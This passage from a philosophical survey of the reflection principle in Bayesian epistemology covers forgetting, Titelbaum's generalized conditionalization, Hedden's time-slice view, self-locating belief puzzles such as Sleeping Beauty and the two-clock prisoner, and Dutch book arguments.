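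This means that Talbott should keep his certainty before the change, however low he expects his credence to fall. After the change, his credence should equal his expectation of his earlier credence. In Spohn's example, you have forgotten the day of a dental appointment. You can't coherently guess that it is on Wednesday while thinking that yesterday, when you still knew, you were quite sure it was on Tuesday.

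The principle covers every case only if every change of credence is either favourable or unfavourable, which Spohn calls the *no-neutrality condition*. Suppose you are convinced today that you will be healthy next year, and tomorrow, having learned nothing, you are equally convinced that you won't be. Spohn finds it odd to be indifferent to this. You should reject a change that has no good reason behind it. He thinks the deeper explanation is that credences are judged by a single standard, truth, whereas changes of character can be better in one respect and worse in another. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive.

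Some changes combine learning and forgetting. You might learn that you have a meeting with the president on Friday and at the same moment forget that you had promised the same hour to the vice-president. Spohn would treat this as two changes, one favourable and one unfavourable. But if you forget something first and then learn something else, your present self can neither trust the final opinion nor dismiss it. You can trust only the opinion you would have reached if you had learned the new thing without forgetting the old one. Spohn offers no general method for working out what that opinion would be.

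In Shangri-La, the principle settles what the traveller should believe on the mountain road but not what she should believe on arrival. On the road, she regards her state on arrival as the worse one, so she stays certain. On arrival, she regards her state on the road as the better one, but she doesn't know what it was. She was certain of the mountains if she went that way and certain of the sea if she didn't. Her expectation of her earlier credence in the mountains is therefore 1 × P₁(mountains) + 0 × P₁(sea), which equals P₁(mountains), so any credence on arrival satisfies the principle. To get 0.5, she has to look back to the start of the journey, when she had only the coin to go on.

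### Titelbaum's rule for lost certainties

Titelbaum's rule makes that comparison with the start explicit. He introduced it, as *Generalized Conditionalization*, in *Unlearning What You Have Learned* (2007), and developed it in his book *Quitting Certainties*. List everything the agent is certain of at each of two times. Let G be the conjunction of the certainties she has gained by the later time, and L the conjunction of those she has lost. Then

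P₁(A | L) = P₀(A | G),

provided that she does not give L zero credence later or G zero credence earlier. If she has lost nothing, this is ordinary conditionalization. If she has only lost things, it is conditionalization in reverse, and her earlier credences are what she would get by conditionalizing her later ones on whatever she has forgotten.

The justification is what Wilson (2014), reviewing *Quitting Certainties*, describes as suppositional consistency. Your credences should be the same whether you are certain of one thing and suppose another, or suppose the first and are certain of the second. For example, a falling barometer is equally good evidence of rain whether you know that it fell or only suppose that it did.

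D'Alfonso (2014), in another review of the book, applies the rule to Shangri-La. Between the start and the arrival, the traveller gains a certainty about her route and loses it again, so G and L are both empty and her credence on arrival must equal her credence at the start, 0.5. Her apparent memory of the mountains makes no difference, since she knew from the start that she would have it. If we compare the road with the arrival, L is the fact that she went by the mountains, and the rule requires only that her credence that she went by the mountains, given that she did, be 1. Like Spohn's principle, the rule then does not settle her credence on arrival.

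The rule also gives the missing method for someone who forgets one thing and learns another, as long as she can say what she will have forgotten. Suppose Nora sees on Saturday morning that her barometer has fallen, and leaves for the airport with credence 0.6 that it will rain at home that day. In a month she will have forgotten the reading, but a neighbour will tell her whether the lawn was wet on Saturday evening. Whatever the barometer reads, the lawn is wet on 90% of rainy days and, because of a sprinkler, on 30% of dry ones.

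| Neighbour's report | Nora's present credence in this report | Her credence in rain next month | Her credence next month, given the forgotten reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet lawn | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Dry lawn | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Nora's present credence in rain is 0.6, but her expected later credence is about 0.47, so belief reflection fails. If she instead averages the figures in the last column, she gets 0.6. If she learned at the airport that her credence next month would be 0.67, she could infer that the neighbour had reported a wet lawn, and should adopt 0.82. She should defer to what her later self would think *if reminded*. In the chapter *Generalized Conditionalization* (2012), Titelbaum derives a version of reflection for agents who both gain and lose information.

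Smith's main objection is that memories usually fade gradually. If he becomes even slightly unsure that he rolled a six and has no other relevant certainties, the rule drops his credence straight from 1 to 1/6. His certainty that he *seems* to remember a six might keep his credence at 0.99, but that certainty will fade too, and then the rule drops his credence to 1/6. Titelbaum allows that his framework doesn't fit every situation, and Smith accepts that it works well for a few chosen moments, such as before the roll, just after it and a year later.

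The rule also takes the list of certainties as given. Spohn points out that people sometimes become more certain because they have forgotten a possibility. An inspector who forgets about the third suspect may become sure that one of the other two is guilty. In the formula, this new certainty is part of G, just as it would be if the inspector had found an alibi for the third suspect. Someone who uses the rule must therefore first check that each new certainty came from evidence.

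### The time-slice view

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that rationality makes any demands across times. On this view, what you ought to believe now depends only on your present mental state, and your beliefs about your own past or future opinions matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes lists Sarah Moss as another defender of this view.

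Hedden imagines a machine that destroys a person in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both duplicates, as one or as neither. But if she learns, before stepping in, what one of the duplicates will think about quantum mechanics, she can decide whether to agree without settling that question. Hedden concludes that reflection is too narrow because it applies only to one's own future self. He also argues that a person can respond only to her present perspective, which does not include experiences that have left no trace in her mind.

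He replaces conditionalization with a rule that applies at each moment. On his view, there is one rational starting set of credences, and your credence in any proposition should be the one this set gives it conditional on your total present evidence. He replaces reflection with deference to anyone you regard as an *expert*, meaning someone who has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. This could be your later self, a weather forecaster or your earlier self at breakfast ten years ago.

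On the mountain road, the traveller's evidence includes seeing the mountains, so her credence is 1. In Shangri-La, it includes only an apparent memory that she would have had whichever road she took, so her credence is 0.5. She shouldn't defer to her later self while on the road, because that self has less evidence and is not an expert. She also does nothing wrong by becoming less certain, because no rule connects the two credences.

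Critics have objected that this is too lenient when someone has forgotten for a bad reason. Suppose a man's racial bias makes him forget all the evidence against something he wants to believe. Hedden replies that if the man has since lost the bias and has no idea what it did, his belief is rational, just as it would be if the bias had merely kept him away from bookshops where he might have found the evidence. Hedden says the forgetting is a misfortune that leaves him worse off but doesn't make him irrational. This is hard to accept as a judgment of the man, but it causes no problem for someone deciding whether to defer. If the man could foresee the forgetting, he would know that his later self would have less evidence and so would not be an expert on Hedden's definition.

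The view's bigger drawback is that it assumes any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. Without this assumption, Hedden would need some other way to criticize a physicist who changes his favourite theory every few hours for no reason. Hedden argues that the same evidence can't support opposite conclusions, and that if several opinions were equally permissible, holding one of them would be arbitrary. Spohn thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe in a single correct starting point, and he doubts they can meet it. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to replace rules that apply across time with rules that apply at a single moment have failed, and sketches another.

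Titelbaum takes no position on this assumption. Wilson notes that adding it to Titelbaum's rule gives essentially the same results as conditionalizing one starting set of credences on whatever the agent is certain of at each time. Without it, the two approaches can give different results. Suppose a juror starts with credence 0.7 that the accused is guilty, becomes certain after hearing a witness, and then forgets the testimony. Under Titelbaum's rule, her credence returns to 0.7. On Hedden's view, it should be whatever her remaining evidence supports, which might be 0.6.

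### What a forgetful person should do

These points all imply that someone who still remembers should keep her present credence in whatever she expects to forget, even if her later self will be blameless. If she will also learn something, she should work out what she would think if she had both the new information and what she will have forgotten, as Nora did with the barometer and the lawn.

A person may not know whether her credence will drop because she forgets something or because she gets new evidence. Suppose an engineer has just inspected a valve and has credence 0.95 that it is sound. She learns that in a year her credence will be 0.5. She thinks there is an 80% chance that she will have forgotten the inspection and a 20% chance that a report will have given her good reason for doubt. Forgetting has no bearing on whether the valve is sound, so her credence now should be 0.8 × 0.95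 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The more carefully she keeps records, the less likely forgetting is to explain the drop, and the further she should lower her credence today.

After forgetting, she should first look for a record of what she used to think, and ask how likely she would be to find the same record if it were false. In Shangri-La, a notebook entry reading "mountains" is no evidence if the guardians forge one for every sea traveller, but it is good evidence if they rarely do. If she finds no record, she should return to what she thought before she learned the thing she has forgotten, and add whatever she has learned since. Bradley (2021) recommends a similar return to earlier credences for people who have come to doubt their own reasoning.

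## What to do when the later self will not know when or where it is

A later self that remembers everything and reasons perfectly may still not deserve deference if it doesn't know what time it is. The philosopher John Collins devised an especially clear example, which Arntzenius published alongside Shangri-La.

### A prisoner with two clocks

A prisoner has two clocks in his cell, and clock A is always an hour ahead of clock B. He knows that one of them is right, and he thinks each is equally likely to be. He also knows that his jailer has tossed a fair coin and will turn out the light at midnight if it landed heads, but leave it on all night if it landed tails. It is now early evening, and his credence in heads is 1/2. What should he expect his credence in heads to be at 11:30?

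Suppose clock A is right. At 11:30, it will read 11:30 and clock B will read 10:30. Neither clock will have reached midnight, so the light will give him no evidence about the coin, and his credence in heads will still be 1/2.

Now suppose that clock B is right. At 11:30 it will read 11:30 and clock A will read 12:30. The light will be on, because it isn't midnight yet, but the prisoner won't know that this is the reason. For all he can tell, midnight passed half an hour ago and the coin landed tails. He will have four combinations to consider:

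| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Clock A is right, so it is 12:30 | 1/4, but the light would be off | 1/4 |
| Clock B is right, so it is 11:30 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The light rules out the top left cell. Three equally likely cells remain, and the coin landed heads in only one of them, so his credence in heads will be 1/3.

His expected credence at 11:30 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12, which is less than his present 1/2, so belief reflection fails. The conditional form fails too. He will have credence 1/3 at 11:30 only if clock B is right, and which clock is right has no bearing on the coin. His present credence in heads, conditional on his 11:30 credence being 1/3, should therefore still be 1/2.

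The prisoner forgets nothing, learns nothing false and conditionalizes correctly, so he meets both of Briggs's conditions. His case violates the assumption that his possible pieces of evidence form a partition. If clock A is right, by 11:30 he will have learned only that the light was on when clock A read 11:30. If clock B is right, he will have learned that it was on when clock A read 12:30. Both pieces of evidence can be true, so they are not mutually exclusive.

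Briggs's correction still gives the right answer, but the usual shortcut for calculating it doesn't. D is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the prisoner should raise the later credence by 1/6, back to 1/2. The shortcut compares the later credence with what the later evidence supports, which here is also 1/3, so it would make D zero. It leaves out the fact that he will have this evidence at 11:30. He can use that fact now to infer that clock B is right, but he won't be able to use it then.

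Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, replied to Arntzenius's examples. In their terms, 11:30 is not a *stopping time* for the prisoner, meaning a moment that he can recognize when it arrives. The importance of this is easy to check by choosing moments that he can recognize:

- When clock A reads 11:30, his credence will be 1/2 whichever clock is right.
- When clock B reads 11:30, there is a 1/4 chance that the light will be off, which would make him certain of heads. There is a 3/4 chance that it will be on, which would leave him at 1/3. His expected credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

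Belief reflection holds at both moments. The prisoner can trust the opinion he will have when a particular clock shows a particular time, but not the one he will have at 11:30.

### No clock, and too many places

Arntzenius's own prisoner enters the cell at 6 p.m. under the same arrangement, but he has no clock and only a rough sense of time. As the evening passes and the light stays on, he thinks it more and more likely that midnight has passed and that the coin landed tails. At some point, he may find three possibilities equally likely: heads before midnight, tails before midnight and tails after midnight. His credence in heads is then 1/3. If this happens at 11:59, nothing has yet occurred that could distinguish heads from tails.

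At 6 p.m. he can foresee this change roughly but, as Arntzenius noticed, not exactly. If he knew exactly what credences about the time he would have at 11:59, he could wait until he had them and conclude that it was 11:59.

In the duplication case, the uncertainty is about place. Suppose you are certain that you are on Earth, and you know that at midnight tonight someone will create a perfect duplicate of you on Mars. Tomorrow, before you have looked around, you and the duplicate will have the same experiences and apparent memories. Arntzenius thinks that you should then no longer be certain where you are. If you treat the two locations alike, your credence that you are on Earth will drop from 1 to 1/2, even though you have forgotten nothing. Credence also spread at Shangri-La, but only one of the two histories in that case was real, whereas here someone really is in each place. Arntzenius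 recognized that some people would insist on remaining certain. Even if that is permissible, Reflection still faces a problem as long as spreading your credence is permissible too.

In the duplication case, only the person's belief about their own location changes, whereas the prisoners' uncertainty about the time also changes their credence in an ordinary fact about a coin. The same seems to happen in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has produced most of the literature on self-locating belief.

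### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers explain an experiment to Beauty and put her to sleep. They will wake her briefly on Monday and then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget having been awake. If a fair coin lands heads, she will sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they will wake her again on Tuesday, in exactly the state she was in on Monday morning. When she wakes up, what should her credence in heads be?

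Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, introduced philosophers to the puzzle and argued that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. When she wakes, there are three possibilities: Monday and heads (H1), Monday and tails (T1), or Tuesday and tails (T2). Elga's argument has three steps.

1. Suppose someone told her that the coin landed tails. She would be in T1 or T2, which feel exactly alike and belong to the same course of events, so she should give them equal credence. T1 and T2 must therefore already be equally likely.
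2. The researchers need the result of the toss only on Monday night, so they could wait until then to toss the coin, and this shouldn't affect her credence. Suppose that they do wait, and that someone tells her it is Monday. She would then be considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. H1 and T1 must therefore also be equally likely.
3. The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3. Only H1 is a case of heads.

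The frequencies agree. In a thousand runs of the experiment there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that her credence should stay at 1/2. Beauty knew all along that she would wake up, and on Lewis's view, only new and relevant evidence should change a credence. He accepted step 1, so H1 gets 1/2 and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. If she then learns that it is Monday, T2 drops out and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If the researchers have yet to toss the coin, she is then 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, which Lewis admitted was strange. Nick Bostrom described a more extreme case, in which tails leads to a million further awakenings. A follower of Lewis who learns that it is Monday must then be almost certain of heads.

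Bostrom is a *double halfer*, someone who thinks that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. The three positions compare with her Sunday credence of 1/2 as follows:

| Position | Heads on waking | Heads on learning that it is Monday | Where reflection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | On waking |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | On learning the day |
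| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | Nowhere |

Lewis's answer obeys reflection only until Beauty learns what day it is, although people sometimes count obeying reflection in its favour. On Sunday, a Lewisian halfer has credence 1/2 in heads, but she can be sure that it will rise to 2/3 if the researchers tell her the day on Monday afternoon. A thirder's credence would return to 1/2 at that point, matching her credence on Sunday.

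Double halfers avoid any mismatch but need an unusual way of updating. If Beauty's credences in H1, T1 and T2 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, ordinary conditionalization on learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3. Bostrom argues that his model is nevertheless consistent with Bayesian updating. Some double halfers adopt a different rule, on which Beauty responds to learning that a location is not hers by moving her credence in that location to the remaining locations in the same possible world. Her credence in heads then stays at 1/2.

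*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) gives an example that counts heavily against this rule. You know it is June but have no idea which day. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads on any day except June 1, you will die within five seconds. Five seconds pass and you are still alive. Ordinary conditionalization makes you almost sure of tails, with credence 1/31 in heads. Under this rule, however, all the credence you gave to heads moves to June 1, so you are now 1/2 confident that it is June 1 and the coin landed heads.

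### Three explanations of the mismatch

*The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location* (2017) points out that Beauty's story combines three problems. She is uncertain what day it is, she may have forgotten something, and on Sunday she is predicting her own beliefs. Philosophers who accept 1/3 have disagreed about which one explains why reflection fails.

Elga attributed the change in Beauty's credence to self-location. Between Sunday and Monday she gets no new information about what the world is like, and she forgets nothing, because the researchers give her the drug only after her first awakening. He argued that her credence changes because what day it is becomes relevant to how the coin landed. When she wakes on Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday, so her overall credence is an average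 of the two. On Sunday she had no such average to take. Elga concluded that a perfectly rational person can foresee a change in her credence even if she will neither learn nor forget anything.

Monton (2002), in *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, replied that Beauty does forget something, namely what day it is. To answer the objection that her belief "it is Sunday" has only gone out of date, Monton measures time in 24-hour periods that start at 11 a.m. Beauty falls asleep at 11 p.m. on Sunday and wakes at 9 a.m. on Monday, so she is still in the same period. She knew which period it was when she fell asleep, but on waking she no longer knows.

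Monton also held that the time was already relevant on Sunday. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 then because she knew what day it was. If she had thought it equally likely to be any day of the week, with Tuesday ruling out heads and every other day leaving it at 1/2, her credence in heads would have been 3/7.

Lewis's premise that only new evidence changes a credence fails for similar reasons. In Monton's example, a man wakes in a windowless room, sees that his clock reads 11 a.m. and concludes that it is light outside. He then drops the clock and forgets whether it showed a.m. or p.m. He should become less confident that it is light, because he has lost evidence.

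Van Fraassen's appeal to vague opinions helped with forgetting, but Monton rejected it as a defence here. On this defence, Beauty's opinion about heads on waking could cover the whole range from 0, which would be right on Tuesday, to 1/2, which would be right on Monday and matches her Sunday credence. The standard way to update a vague opinion is to conditionalize every precise credence function in the range, and conditionalization can't raise a credence of 0. Beauty's opinion would therefore still extend down to 0 after she learned that it was Monday, when it should be definite.

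A third explanation is that the problem seemed to threaten the standard principles only because philosophers had described it badly. Suppose Beauty starts with a credence of 1/4 in each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. "I am awake today" then has a probability of 3/4. When she wakes, she learns that it is true. This rules out heads and Tuesday, and ordinary conditionalization takes her credence in heads to 1/3. Ackermans mentions Horgan and Milano as having argued for 1/3 in this general way, and Milano holds that the answer obeys the standard principles.

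More generally, let α be the probability that it is Monday, given heads, before Beauty takes into account that she is awake. Her credence in heads on waking is then α/(1 + α). This is 1/3 if α is 1/2, and Lewis's 1/2 if α is 1. The formula narrows the dispute to the value of α. The starting credences can be read as conditional, in reply to the objection that Beauty never has them because on Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday. In the same way, a traveller packing for Vienna can ask how likely it is to be cold "today", supposing that today is the day she arrives.

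This shows that 1/3 is compatible with conditionalization, but it doesn't give Beauty any reason to adopt 1/3 on Sunday. Milano defends reflection by arguing that the principle doesn't apply to Monday morning, because Beauty won't recognize it as Monday. The same explanation applies to the prisoner with two clocks, and it is the best of the three. Monton's explanation doesn't extend to that prisoner, who never knew which clock was right and so couldn't have forgotten the time.

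Bradley (2011) disputes that the passing of time can change such credences. *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* argues that, in an important range of cases, acquiring a belief about the time should not affect beliefs about what the world is like, and it defends this claim against the prisoner and Sleeping Beauty examples.

### Shifted conditionalization

Ordinary conditionalization needs some adjustment for self-locating beliefs even if nobody loses track of the time. Suppose that on Friday Nora can see that it isn't raining, so her credence in "it is raining now" is 0. Conditionalization would keep it there for ever. *Shifted conditionalization* avoids this by asking what she used to think *would* be true:

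P₁(A) = P₀(A will be true | E will be true)

Here E is everything she learns, and "will be true" means true once she has updated. Suppose that on Friday Nora has credence 0.6 that it will be raining when she reads the barometer on Saturday, given that the barometer will have fallen. When she sees on Saturday that it has fallen, her credence in "it is raining now" should be 0.6. To apply the rule, she first moves each possibility forward to what it implies about Saturday, then conditionalizes as usual. The first step makes no difference for a proposition that can't change its truth value, such as that the coin landed heads on Sunday.

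Schwarz explains in *Dynamic rationality* that he and Chris Meacham arrived at this rule separately and that it has the traditional virtues of conditionalization. For example, under the usual idealized conditions, no other rule gives later beliefs as high an expected accuracy. But he doubts that they have convinced anyone. He thinks this is because most philosophers reject rules linking past beliefs to present ones, and hold that a person should believe what her present evidence supports. *Diachronic Norms for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2017) discusses this response and another, which denies that anyone believes things whose truth changes over time.

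Shifting doesn't remove the prisoner's mismatch. Which clock is right and how the coin landed are both fixed facts, so the rule gives him the same 1/3 when clock A reads 12:30 and the light is on.

For Beauty, the rule gives a fourth answer. On Sunday she is certain that it will be Monday when she next wakes, and nothing she expects to see then bears on the coin. She should therefore wake with credence 1/2 in heads and certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this *steadfast halfing*. It works on Monday, but if the coin lands tails, she will wake on Tuesday wrongly certain that it is Monday.

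### An accuracy argument for one half

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks how Beauty should plan to update if she wants her later beliefs to be as accurate as possible. Ideally she would follow shifted conditionalization, but if the coin lands tails, she can't do so from Monday to Tuesday because the researchers will have reset her mind. She will then wake on Tuesday with the same beliefs she had when she woke on Monday.

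Suppose first that she knows the coin landed tails. If she is certain on both mornings that it is Monday, her squared error is 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, for a total of 1. If her credence that it is Monday is 1/2 on both mornings, her squared error is 1/4 each time, for a total of 1/2. Schwarz concludes that when a belief will occur twice, both occurrences should count equally.

In the real experiment she doesn't know how the coin landed, so she must also decide how much weight two awakenings after tails should have against one after heads. Let x be her credence in heads on waking. If she *averages* the errors within each outcome, the expected error is

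½(1 − x)² + ½x²,

which is smallest when x is 1/2. If she *adds* them, the error after tails counts twice:

½(1 − x)² + ½x² + ½x².

This is smallest when x is 1/3. Schwarz prefers averaging, which gives a credence of 1/2 to H1 and 1/4 each to T1 and T2. The same method gives 2/3 for heads once she learns that it is Monday, so he reaches Lewis's position.

His main argument for averaging concerns Fred, who lives on a planet with two moons. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy Fred's body and recreate it on the first moon. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will create a second copy on the other moon. If Fred adds the errors, he should plan to wake up 2/3 confident of tails, although he will have learned nothing relevant. By the same reasoning, anyone undecided about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which people constantly split, should become steadily more confident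 in it just because time is passing.

These results look wrong, but part of Schwarz's case against them is that Fred would violate reflection about an ordinary fact. Someone who already doubts reflection in such cases can't use that argument to settle the matter. Schwarz also argues, without relying on reflection, that if accuracy scores are positive, adding them makes it better to split into many people with very inaccurate beliefs than to remain one person with accurate ones.

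One might also object that if the coin lands heads, nobody resets Beauty's mind, so she could follow the ideal rule. Schwarz replies that what is rational for her can't depend on a coin toss whose outcome she doesn't know. If it could, she would be required to wake up certain of heads whenever the coin landed heads.

Schwarz nonetheless agrees that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3, for much the same reasons as the thirders. He denies that she should believe what that evidence supports, because he thinks her earlier beliefs constrain her later ones. He thinks the dispute about Beauty is about whether there are rational requirements that apply across times. Hedden's time-slice view, on which only present evidence matters, therefore favours 1/3.

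The end of the experiment raises a difficulty for thirders. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz discusses Kenny Easwaran's question of how confident Beauty should be on Wednesday, after the experiment, that the coin landed heads. The intuitive answer is 1/2, so a thirder has to explain why her credence should fall to 1/3 during the experiment and then return to 1/2.

### What if Beauty dreams?

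Ackermans replied to the Lewisian halfers in January 2026 by giving Beauty a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, before the researchers might wake her. She can reason in the dream but doesn't know which day it is.

During the dream, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since she will have the dream however the coin lands. Part of that 1/2 must go to heads and Tuesday, because she could be dreaming on a Tuesday when nobody will wake her. Her credence in heads and Monday, y, is therefore less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads and Tuesday, so her credence in heads becomes y/(y + 1/2), which is also less than 1/2. If the four combinations of coin result and day were equally likely during the dream, y would be 1/4 and her credence in heads on waking would be 1/3.

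Ackermans then uses this against Schwarz's accuracy rule. If Beauty updates directly from Sunday to waking, averaging gives 1/2 for heads. If she updates from Sunday to the dream and then from the dream to waking, averaging gives 1/4 for each combination at the first stage and 1/3 for heads at the second. A halfer could insist that she always start from her most recent credences, but then her credence in heads would depend on whether she had dreamed, even though the dream told her nothing about the coin.

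The argument depends on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday. In Ackermans's version, as in Elga's, they erase it however the coin lands, while in Schwarz's they erase it only after tails. If Beauty dreamed on Tuesday after heads in Schwarz's version, she would remember Monday, so a dreamer with no such memory could already rule out its being Tuesday after heads. Averaging would then give 1/2 at both stages. Schwarz notes that his argument would work even if Beauty were awake on that Tuesday, as long as nobody had erased her memory. He therefore has an answer for his own version, but to extend it to the original he would have to explain why erasing the memory of someone who will sleep all day should change what she ought to believe on Monday.

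The argument does not work against double halfers, as Ackermans acknowledges, because they reject its method of updating on being woken. They still have to deal with the June example. On balance, the thirders have the better case on the original problem, though Schwarz is right that their answer is much harder to reject for someone who thinks only present evidence matters.

### How to restate reflection

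The first repair is to make sure both selves are considering the same claim. In an example from a blog post, Schwarz sees dark clouds gathering and knows he will soon believe, correctly, that it is raining. He shouldn't believe it yet, because his later belief will be about a later time. In *Experts with self-locating beliefs*, he compares this to talking on the phone to a friend who is two kilometres ahead of you on the same path. If she reports strawberries "here", you should conclude that there are strawberries two kilometres further on.

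For a later time t, the restated principle is

P₀(A will be true at t) = E₀[P₁(A)],

where P₁ is the person's credence function at t. If Nora expects her Saturday credence in "it is raining now" to be 0.4, her Friday credence that it will be raining then should be 0.4. This deals with every case in which a belief simply goes out of date. It does nothing for the prisoners, or for Beauty if she is a thirder, because "the coin landed heads" already means the same thing at both times.

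Those cases need a second repair, similar to asking what a forgetful person would think if reminded. The present self should defer to what the later self would think *if told the time*:

P₀(A will be true at t) = E₀[P₁(A), once told that it is t].

At 11:30 the prisoner's credence in heads may be 1/3, but if someone told him that it was 11:30, he would know that the light was bound to be on and would return to 1/2. The same is true of the prisoner without a clock at 11:59. A thirder who learns that it is Monday also returns to 1/2. If nobody will be there to tell the later self the time, the present self can choose a moment that the later self will recognize, such as when a particular clock shows a certain time. The prisoner without a clock could choose the moment when the light goes out or, if it stays on, when breakfast arrives. At that moment he will be certain of heads or certain of tails,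 with equal probability, so his expected credence in heads is 1/2.

Lewisian halfers have to reject the repaired principle, since on their view Beauty's credence in heads would be 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. They can keep a version of it by averaging over her awakenings. If the researchers always tell her the day, her credence in heads will be 2/3 after heads. After tails it will be 2/3 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, which averages 1/3. The expected average is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. But this version is no longer advice about deferring to a particular later self, because Beauty has to combine the opinions of two.

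On any view of the case, if Beauty is awake on Tuesday and learns what day it is, she will be certain of tails. She knows this on Sunday, but she shouldn't be certain of tails then, because if the coin lands heads she will be asleep on Tuesday and have no considered opinion to include in the average. Likewise, a patient who will survive an operation only if it succeeds can be sure that any opinion she has about it tomorrow will be favourable, but this should not reassure her today. We should therefore defer to a later self only if that self could hold an opinion however the facts turn out.

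The repaired principle also fails under duplication, but for a different reason. Before midnight, the question of whether "I am on Earth" will be true tomorrow has no single answer, because two people will then remember being you, one on Earth and the other on Mars. Telling each of them where they are would make one certain of being on Earth and the other certain of being on Mars. Both would be right, so you would have no single later opinion to match. Schwarz describes a similar case, in which someone splits into a person on Mars and a person on Venus, as one possibility for the world but two for the person, both of which will be actual.

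## Whether a mismatch can be turned into a sure loss

Van Fraassen originally argued for reflection on the grounds that a bookmaker could make a *Dutch book* against anyone who violates it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each seem fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. The arithmetic is sound, but philosophers still disagree about whether the loser has made a mistake.

### The three bets

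Suppose Lena has an even chance of taking LSQ, the drug that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly. Let F be the proposition that she can fly. Her present credence in F, conditional on her later being 0.99 confident in F, is 0.01, but the conditional form of reflection requires it to be 0.99.

Call the possible later credence r, her present credence in F on the supposition that she reaches it n, and the probability that she reaches it d. Here r = 0.99, n = 0.01 and d = 0.5. As Briggs sets out the argument, there are three bets:

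1. Today, Lena sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly. The price is n, or 1 cent, and the sale counts only if her later credence in F is r.
2. Today, she also bets on her own later credence. She wins (1 − d)(r − n) if it is r and loses d(r − n) if it isn't. Both amounts are 49 cents.
3. Tomorrow, and only if her credence in F is then r, she buys a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly. The price is r, or 99 cents.

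| | Drug, and she can fly | Drug, and she can't fly | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$0.99 | +$0.01 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$0.49 | +$0.49 | −$0.49 |
| Bet 3 | +$0.01 | −$0.99 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.49 | −$0.49 | −$0.49 |

If Lena takes the drug, she sells a ticket for 1 cent and buys an identical one for 99 cents, so she loses 98 cents whether or not she can fly. The second bet pays her 49 cents if she takes the drug and costs her 49 cents if she doesn't. She therefore loses d(r − n), or 49 cents per dollar staked, in every case. If r were lower than n, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet.

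The same three bets work against someone who plans not to conditionalize, if the bookmaker replaces "her later credence is r" with "she learns E". So the argument matters even to people who never believed in reflection. If they dismiss the bets in Lena's case, they need to explain why similar bets should count in favour of conditionalization.

### What the loss proves

Christensen, who invented LSQ, dismissed both arguments. Suppose Nora's credence in rain is 0.4 and her neighbour's is 0.6. A bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on rain from Nora for 40 cents and sell one to the neighbour for 60 cents. Nora and her neighbour are then sure to lose 20 cents between them, but neither is at fault for disagreeing. Christensen thought the same was true when a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

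Briggs replies that people need to agree more with their later selves than with strangers, because otherwise they couldn't plan or draw inferences. They should be free to change their minds, but not to adopt a policy of changing them in ways they now consider senseless. Briggs therefore keeps the betting argument for conditionalization and looks for how the betting argument for reflection differs from it.

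Briggs distinguishes incoherence from *self-doubt*, which means suspecting oneself of incoherence. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because the two can't both be true, whereas someone who believes *that she believes* both is doubting herself. She must be wrong about either A or her own beliefs, but what she supposes about herself is not contradictory.

To find out which problem a Dutch book reveals, Briggs holds fixed the bets that a person actually makes and asks how those bets would pay in other possible situations, including those in which the person's credences would have been different. If the bets lose in every situation, the person is incoherent. Suppose Lena doesn't take the drug, so she makes only the first two bets and loses 49 cents. If she had taken it and couldn't fly, the same two bets would have won her 50 cents, so her loss reveals only self-doubt.

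If she does take the drug, she makes all three bets, and with these numbers they lose in every situation. This fits a point Briggs takes from Maher, that going through with such a change of mind violates conditionalization but expecting it does not. Briggs adds that self-doubt may be entirely appropriate, for instance if someone is going to force the drug on her.

Anna Mahtani found a case that this test gets wrong. Suppose Lena will also know tomorrow exactly how confident she is. Her later credence is then part of her evidence. Because the test assumes that her evidence is true, it leaves out the situations in which she would have won and counts her as incoherent. But knowing that she is 0.99 confident would not make her confidence any more trustworthy.

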